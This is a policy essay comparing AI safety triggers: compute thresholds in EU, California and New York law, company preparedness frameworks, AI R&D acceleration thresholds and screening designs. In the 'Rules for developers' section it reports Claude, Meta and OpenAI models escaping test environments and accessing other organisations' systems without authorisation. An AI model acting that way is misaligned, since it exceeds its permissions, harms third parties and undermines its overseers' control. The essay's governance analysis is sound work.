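OpenAI (2025) announced in October that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified one. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until that verification or 2030, whichever came first, and its rights to models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to prefer an early date, and Microsoft a late one. In the five-ability example,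 if the panel had met in 2028, each company could have found a reasonable definition that suited it.

The heads of OpenAI and Microsoft had publicly played down the idea of AGI while the companies' contract depended on it. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called it "not a super useful term". He and Pachocki instead set a goal of a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and said they would define what that meant when the time came.

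In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their contract's definition of AGI had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). Two months later, they replaced the open-ended terms with fixed dates. OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. OpenAI (2026) said the change would make the partnership simpler and more predictable, and Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead.

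## Do training-compute thresholds pick out the most capable models?

Laws on advanced AI need a trigger that a company and a regulator can both check, which the AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft lacked. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York all chose training compute. Training compute is easy to count, but it has become a poor guide to which models are most capable.

### The thresholds

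The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those advanced enough to cause large-scale harm. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* puts a model in this group if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators presume it has if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The EU amended other parts of the Act in 2026 but kept this figure.

Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to reach it, and explain how they estimated the compute, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* (2025). They can then contest the presumption.

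California's threshold is ten times higher. The state's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who trains one must publish basic information about it on release and report serious safety incidents. Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summaries of their risk assessments.

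New York's RAISE Act uses the same two figures and takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* shows. The original version applied to developers who had spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that an amendment replaced this spending test with California's revenue test. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

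President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. ESMC, the protein model that took 2.37 × 10^23 FLOP to train, would have exceeded the biological threshold. It is far below 10^25 FLOP, and the California and New York laws wouldn't cover it at any size because they apply only to models designed for general use.

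### The case for counting compute

Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that training compute is the best single measure for deciding which models deserve a closer look. It rises roughly with capability, developers can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders can check the estimate.

A company can estimate a model's training compute in advance from a few numbers. Suppose it plans to use 20,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second, and expects to get 40% of that speed in practice. Together they would perform 8 × 10^18 operations a second, so the company would pass 10^26 operations after about 145 days. An inspector who knows how many chips the company used and for how long can repeat the calculation.

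Developers can benchmark a model only once it exists. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that under the AI Act's recitals (its explanatory preamble), developers are expected to know in advance that they will pass the compute threshold, because training takes so much planning.

A run of this size is also hard to hide and too expensive for most companies. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, it would cost about $139 million, so a threshold of 10^26 FLOP excludes small developers and university laboratories without an explicit exemption. A run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $14 million at the same price, which many more organisations could afford.

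### What counts as training?

Developers now do much of their work after pretraining, sometimes with the help of other models, so a model's total training compute depends on which computations the law includes.

| | EU AI Act | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Fine-tuning | included | included | included |
| Generating synthetic training data | included | not mentioned | not mentioned |
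| Distillation | includes the original model's compute | not mentioned | clause removed in 2026 |

The EU counts training compute most broadly. The recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya includes compute used for anything intended to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. For a distilled model, the Commission's guidelines also count the original model's compute, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The article describes this rule as a way of deciding whether the smaller model qualifies as general-purpose.

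California and New York count compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer toward their thresholds. Neither law mentions a teacher model's compute. New York's original version covered any model distilled from a frontier model, but the 2026 amendment dropped that clause.

Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a student model on the answers of a teacher model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. California and New York would count only the student's compute, which is a twentieth of their threshold. Including the teacher's compute brings the total to about 2.05 × 10^26 FLOP, above every threshold in the table. A rule that counts the teacher's compute covers students that have inherited dangerous skills, but it also covers weak ones, because even a student small enough to run on a phone would have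 nearly the same total as its teacher.

### Strong models below the threshold

Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. In her view, people who set fixed thresholds overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale.

Later models support her view. DeepSeek's R1 is a clear case because the company published enough to estimate the model's training compute. R1's base model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The reinforcement learning that followed could have added at most about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, even if every chip had run at full speed.

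R1 was therefore well below the EU's threshold, while GPT-4o, at an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, was well above it. Yet R1's average on the maths, science and programming tests discussed earlier was nearly twice GPT-4o's. GPT-4o may have been better at other tasks, such as recalling facts, but a regulator using the threshold to identify the stronger reasoner would have wrongly chosen GPT-4o.

California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP probably puts another pair of models in the wrong order, with GPT-4.5 above it and o3 below, even though o3 scores about 10 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 took an estimated 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI hasn't published o3's compute, but o3's pretraining loss was almost the same as GPT-4o's, which suggests a base model of about the same quality. If that base model took as much compute as GPT-4o is estimated to have taken, o3 would have needed more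 than 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning to pass the threshold, over one and a half times the compute for GPT-4o's entire training.

The most direct evidence is Kaplan's disclosure that most of the 2026 Claude models, including some at the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes him as saying that many used "considerably less", and adds that Anthropic staff confirmed the figure includes reinforcement learning.

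"Most" allows for exceptions, and a commenter on the same post, Vladimir_Nesov, points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26. He guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26. If so, the threshold covers the company's best models but misses others that are nearly as capable.

Developers have fewer legal duties for capable models that fall below the threshold, even when the developer is a large company. In California, training one model with more than 10^26 operations makes a company a "frontier developer", but it has to publish safety information only about its models above that threshold. The law encourages developers to report serious incidents involving their other models but doesn't require it. Anthropic publishes safety reports on many of its models anyway, but another company could legally publish nothing about a very capable model below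 the threshold.

### How a fixed threshold drifts

Even a well-chosen compute threshold soon corresponds to a different level of capability, because training methods become more efficient. A central but very uncertain estimate is that efficiency improves sixfold each year. At that rate, a developer with 10^26 FLOP could build a model a year from now that would take 6 × 10^26 FLOP today, and two years from now one that would take 3.6 × 10^27. The two-year figure would be 9 × 10^26 if efficiency improved threefold a year, and 10^28 if it improved tenfold.

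At the same rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 2.8 × 10^24 in two years, below both the EU's and California's thresholds. To keep covering models with that capability, a regulator would have to divide the threshold by six every year.

As chips improve and computing gets cheaper, more developers can afford 10^26 FLOP, so a fixed threshold covers more companies, even though each model above it may be further from the frontier. A regulator who wants to cover only the leading few might need to raise the threshold. Article 51 requires the Commission to take account of both "algorithmic improvements" and "increased hardware efficiency". These can be reasons to move the threshold in opposite directions, and which matters more depends on whether the aim is to catch a fixed level of danger or only the leading developers.

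The drift also affects proposals for international limits on AI. Many depend on monitoring large groups of chips, assuming that nobody can build a dangerous model without them. backslashN thinks Anthropic's disclosure is very bad news for such plans, because a small unmonitored group of chips may soon be enough, if it isn't already. Vladimir_Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. He guesses that new methods give about a threefold gain, so matching Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 FLOP. His reply is reasonable for now, but another year of sixfold gains would cut that to about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

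### More thinking from the same training

A finished model can also become more capable without more training if it spends longer on each problem. Producing a token takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens and 2 × 10^16 to write 100,000. The longer answer uses a hundred times as much computation and may solve a problem that the shorter one can't, but the model's training compute is the same.

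Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that increasing the computation used to run models weakens rules based on training compute. Two models just under a threshold could differ greatly in capability if one company can afford to let its model reason for much longer. A company could also use far more computation per problem internally than it offers to customers.

None of the three laws counts the computation used to answer users. The EU's count stops at deployment, and the American counts cover only training and later modifications. Ord distinguishes this computation from that used when a model reasons at length during training and developers use the results to improve it. The second kind is easier to include because it is part of reinforcement learning or of making synthetic data.

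Training compute still matters when models reason at length, because a model has to learn to use the extra time well. Epoch AI credited training with about half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain. But a regulator who wants to know what a model can do has to test it with as much thinking time as a determined user could buy.

### A first filter

Supporters of thresholds have a good answer to some of these objections. Heim and Koessler want compute to pick out models for closer scrutiny, such as testing. The results, rather than compute alone, would then determine which precautions a developer must take. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on implementing California's law, similarly describes the law as meant to produce evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy.

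Compute thresholds can be defended as a first filter that decides which models get further tests. This is a convincing reply to the complaint that thresholds catch unimpressive models. If GPT-4o passes 10^25 FLOP and turns out to be harmless, its developer has lost some time on paperwork and tests. The reply is weak against the complaint that thresholds miss strong models, because a model below the threshold may never get the tests that would have shown it was dangerous.

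The European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. The criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data, as well as compute. R1 could therefore have come under the stricter rules despite its low training compute, but only if officials had noticed it and decided to act. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new Act.

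California's officials have less freedom to change definitions. An earlier draft let the Attorney General adjust them by regulation, but legislators removed that power to satisfy the bill's opponents, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Instead, from 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend changes each year, and the legislature decides whether to make them. If methods become six times as efficient each year, they will be nearly ten times as efficient by that first deadline as they were when the law was enacted. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, yearly reports that may recommend updates start in 2028.

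California's department must also prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply early, and that outsiders can verify. Compute meets all three criteria better than test scores do, so the department may well keep compute as the measure and change only the threshold.

In November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a proposed lower threshold of 10^25 FLOPs would burden smaller developers and help their richer rivals. He said the threshold was about one-hundredth of the training compute of the leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's disclosure a few days later suggests that many leading models used less than ten times the threshold.

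Lawmakers could address much of Sacks's concern by combining a lower compute threshold with a revenue test like California's. This would exempt small companies, but it would also exempt a new company that had raised billions of dollars from investors but had nothing to sell yet. New York's original spending test would have covered such a company once it had spent enough on computing.

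## Should safety rules depend on general capability or on specific dangers?

A general-capability trigger applies a safety rule once a model passes some level of overall capability, or a proxy for it. The compute thresholds in American and European law are triggers of this kind, and a limit on pretraining loss would be another. A domain-specific trigger applies a rule once a model shows a named dangerous ability, such as helping an untrained person make a biological weapon. AI companies' own safety policies rely mainly on domain-specific triggers.

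### The errors each trigger makes

Whether a safety rule is triggered by general capability or by a specific danger, it can burden a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. How often this happens depends on whether dangerous abilities rise with general capability.

| | If dangers follow general capability | If dangers vary separately |
|---|---|---|
| General-capability trigger | Catches most dangerous models, even if nobody foresaw the danger | Burdens strong but harmless models and misses weak models with one dangerous ability |
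| Domain-specific trigger | Catches the dangers on its list and misses the rest | Catches listed dangers even in weak models, but still misses the rest |

Safety rules based on general capability suit hacking fairly well, because hacking shares so much with programming. Rules based on specific dangers are better suited to persuasion and detailed knowledge of dangerous biology, since developers can raise or lower these capabilities separately.

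The choice of trigger also affects what developers do. Under a general trigger, a company that filters dangerous biology out of its training data has the same duties as before, because its model's overall score is unchanged. Under a domain-specific trigger, the filtered model could be exempt from the biological safeguards, which gives the company a reason to filter.

A more basic objection to general triggers is that people can't tell from a high score which precautions to take. Blocking questions about biological viruses won't stop a model from attacking a power grid. But some precautions help against almost any danger, such as protecting the model's weights from theft, reporting incidents and letting outsiders test the model.

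Those precautions are also fairly cheap, so it is easier to accept imposing them where they aren't needed. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and would reliably prevent an attack that does $10 billion of damage. It is worth taking for any model with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of enabling such an attack. If the precaution is to withhold a model worth $1 billion, the chance has to be above 1 in 10. A general capability score may justify the $10 million precaution, but withholding the model requires evidence about the particular danger.

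### What the companies promised

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that under the companies' frameworks, developers name in advance the abilities that would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards, then test for them. In one kind of test, novices simulate the main steps of making a biological weapon, some with a model's help and some without, and the testers compare how often each group succeeds.

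The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each has a "High" level, which requires safeguards before release, and a "Critical" level, which also requires them during development. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025 and in cybersecurity in February 2026. A single trigger based on general capability would have required both sets of safeguards at once, so either the cybersecurity safeguards would have come about seven months too early or the biology safeguards about seven months too late.

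Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm in a particular area if nobody took precautions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally had a single set of safety levels for the whole model, based on the levels laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. A worrying result in one area could move a model to a higher level.

The companies' lists differ from one another, and from the EU's code of practice for developers of the most advanced models.

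| Danger | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Anthropic (May 2025) | EU code (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cyberattacks | yes | yes | under study | yes |
| Faster AI research | yes | yes | yes | not a separate item |
| Manipulation | dropped | yes | no | yes |

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in the same year that Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation. Both companies employ people who study these risks full-time, so their disagreement suggests that any rule that depends on a complete list of dangers may be unreliable.

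The main weakness of domain-specific triggers is that nobody tests for a danger that nobody has thought of. Defenders of these triggers can reply that the list can include abilities developers didn't intend to create. Anthropic says it didn't explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview to hack, but people had worried about AI hacking for years and Anthropic tested for it, so the company knew about the ability before deciding whether to release the model. This reply works when a familiar ability reaches a surprising level, but not when the ability itself is unfamiliar.

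### Re-testing after a fourfold rise

These policies also need a rule for when to test, and the early versions based it on effective compute. In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to run new tests during training whenever effective compute had risen fourfold, and every three months to catch improvements made in other ways. OpenAI's first framework used a twofold rise and Google DeepMind's used a sixfold one, which suggests that nobody knew the right interval.

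Anthropic combined its rule with a safety buffer: the tests were supposed to give a warning while the model was still at a sixth of the dangerous level of effective compute. Suppose the danger begins at 600 units and the warning at 100. A model at 99 units passes, and the next test is due at 396 units, past the warning level but still below the dangerous one.

That works if the dangerous ability rises in step with effective compute. Suppose the developer doubles the training compute and adds a technique worth 1.5 times the compute on most tasks but 5 times on hacking. Overall effective compute has risen only threefold, so no test is due. For hacking it has risen tenfold, from 99 to 990, and the model is well past the danger level. A test under the three-month rule might catch this, but only if it happens before anyone uses the model.

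The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy kept the fourfold figure but applied it to automated tests in areas relevant to the risks. This is an improvement, because a jump in hacking ability would count even if the model's writing stayed the same. OpenAI's 2025 framework dropped the fixed multiple. It covers every frontier model the company plans to release, as well as updates and distilled models with unexpectedly large gains. Which models get tested still depends on general progress, but someone has to judge whether a gain is unexpectedly large.

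### A specific danger with a general measure

AI research is on all three companies' lists, but it differs from the other items because an AI that speeds up research could improve every other ability, including dangerous ones that nobody has listed. Kaplan writes that developers must not allow recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, without human oversight.

The companies define this danger partly by general progress. OpenAI's Critical level includes an AI that brings about a generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. Anthropic's 2024 policy set a threshold of two years of typical progress in one year. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so two years' growth would be 35 × 35, which it rounded to 1,000-fold. The threshold applied to both observed and projected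 growth.

Anthropic's 2026 threshold for AI-accelerated progress likewise covers both observed and expected acceleration. In the public version of an August 2026 report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, and it called exceeding 2 plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

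METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had about doubled, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

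This judgement also drew on general measures. Anthropic had adapted Epoch AI's index for internal use, with results from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. It first used the index in its policy's evaluations for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's progress on the ECI had roughly doubled since October 2025.

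A threshold for the speed of progress requires a better index than a threshold for the level of capability. We can tell whether a model has passed 160 points as long as the index ranks models correctly. Telling whether progress has doubled also requires each point to represent the same increase in capability. Nobody has shown that it does, so twice as many points a year is only weak evidence that progress is exactly twice as fast.

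Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, which is better than relying on the company alone, but a law based on such a threshold would need a regulator with the same access as METR.

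### A ban, an accord and a code

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition is based on general capability and covers a system that matches or exceeds people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The second is based on a specific danger and covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who broke the ban could get up to 20 years in prison.

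A criminal law needs a clearer line than "a broad range". GPT-5 had full or nearly full marks on only three of the ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' profile. Three may not be a broad range, but seven might be. A prosecutor and a defendant could also each choose a list of abilities that suited their case.

The full bill adds "precursor" traits, defined as any that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, and a system with any one of them would be illegal to develop, own, fund or use. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) names two: automating or greatly accelerating AI research, and getting around restrictions and hacking into computers. It points out that the sponsors credit today's models with both abilities in their own press release.

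The criticism is fair, and it applies to any domain-specific trigger that names an ability without giving a level. An AI that runs one routine experiment on its own has automated some research, so it could meet such a trigger. OpenAI's threshold for the same danger, a generation's progress in a fifth of the time, is hard to measure but excludes that system. The sponsors may want to ban today's strongest models, since the bill would also pause advanced development until a new federal agency had rules in place. If so, a pause with a stated scope would be a clearer way to do it than a list of traits.

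The AI researcher Gary Marcus supports such an agency and could accept a temporary pause, even one lasting several years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he opposes the bill because he thinks a permanent, unilateral ban goes too far.

The case for a general limit is strongest if general capability is itself the danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) starts from the argument that AI smarter than people at all cognitive tasks would cause human extinction if developers built it with anything like current methods. It proposes postponing such AI, potentially for decades. If that argument is right, separate tests for hacking and biology would not be enough, because a system that much smarter could find ways to do harm that nobody had thought to test for. People who find the argument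 unconvincing have much less reason to accept a general limit.

The White House chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on "super intelligence", the term Trump now uses for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies with frontier models:

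1. Internal controls monitor capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The accord uses both kinds of trigger, since it applies to frontier models and its first layer names particular risks. But the four layers concern who does the checking and leave the companies to decide how much danger is too much. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

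The EU's code of practice combines the two more fully. It is also voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It applies to models with systemic risk, which in practice usually means those above the Act's compute threshold. Their developers must assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, which partly answers the complaint about incomplete lists. Between full assessments, developers can run lighter tests at points they set by time, training compute or stage of development.

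### Rules for developers

A rule can also apply to the company instead of the model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in 2025, suggesting triggers such as a company's spending on AI research. California's law already does this in part by placing extra duties on developers with high revenue.

One advantage is that the rule covers what happens before a model is finished. Mascellino reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models got out of test environments onto the internet and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have reported similar incidents. A rule that applies only on release would come too late to cover these incidents. If all of a company's models come under the same rules for security and oversight, the company also doesn't have to decide which of its many partly trained models has crossed a threshold.

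Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting how companies use their computing power. Each company would log all its work, sort it by purpose and publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify the figures, and the company would describe about 30 randomly chosen projects. In their example, a company that spends 64% of its computing power on making models more capable would cut this to 19% and use much of the rest to serve customers. In the blog version, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI progress by about a year. They think this is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more lasting.

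This avoids measuring any model's capability, but auditors still have to decide which work makes models more capable. Dean and Larsen admit that a crisp definition is hard to give. They count anything that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety. Teaching a model to find flaws in software, for instance, could count as defence, as progress in programming, or as both.

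Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes publishing how compute is divided, how much AI research AI itself performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. Readers can learn a lot about a large developer from such figures, but nothing about a small company, or a user with a downloaded model, that trains a weak system to do one dangerous thing well.

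### Screening first, then testing

Many of these policies and proposals already point towards a combined design, in which an easily obtained general measure determines which models are tested thoroughly, and the test results determine which safeguards apply. Whether this is good enough depends on how many dangerous models the first stage misses.

Suppose developers release 200 models in a year and ten have a dangerous ability. A thorough test costs $1 million and detects 90% of dangerous models. Eight of the dangerous models are among the 40 with the highest general scores, and the other two are specialised.

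| Who gets the thorough test | Models tested | Cost | Dangerous models found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 200 | $200 million | 9 |
| The top 40 by general score | 40 | $40 million | 7.2 |
| The top 40, plus 10 with suspicious training data | 50 | $50 million | 8.1 |

The general screen saves 80% of the cost and finds 80% as many dangerous models. In the last row, the screen also includes a cheap question about training data, which picks out ten more models, including one of the two specialists. Testing these costs another $10 million and finds nearly one more dangerous model, so the money is well spent. President Biden's executive order similarly set a much lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

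A second way to select models for thorough testing matters more as the general measure becomes less reliable. If half of the dangerous models were specialised or distilled, the top 40 would include only five of the dangerous models, and thorough tests would find 4.5 of them on average. Training compute is useful because companies know it in advance, but some of the strongest models of 2026 fall below California's threshold. A regulator could use compute to decide which companies must prepare for tests, then run a short set of benchmarks on finished models and send any with a high score for thorough testing, whatever their compute.

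The general capability score remains useful after models are tested for specific dangers, because a strong model that passes is more likely to be dangerous than a weak model that passes. Suppose a test misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If 50 of 100 strong models are dangerous, 10 dangerous and 47.5 harmless models would pass on average, so a strong model that passes still has a 17% chance of being dangerous. If two of 100 weak models are dangerous, a weak model that passes has only about a 0.4% chance of being dangerous.

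Safety rules can reasonably require developers of strong models to show that a danger is absent, while requiring developers of weak models to act only if a test finds it. Anthropic did something like this in May 2025, when it put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make weapons. Good evidence about how a model was trained should count too. If a company can show that it filtered dangerous biology out of the training data, the danger is less likely to begin with, so passing a test justifies more confidence that it is absent.
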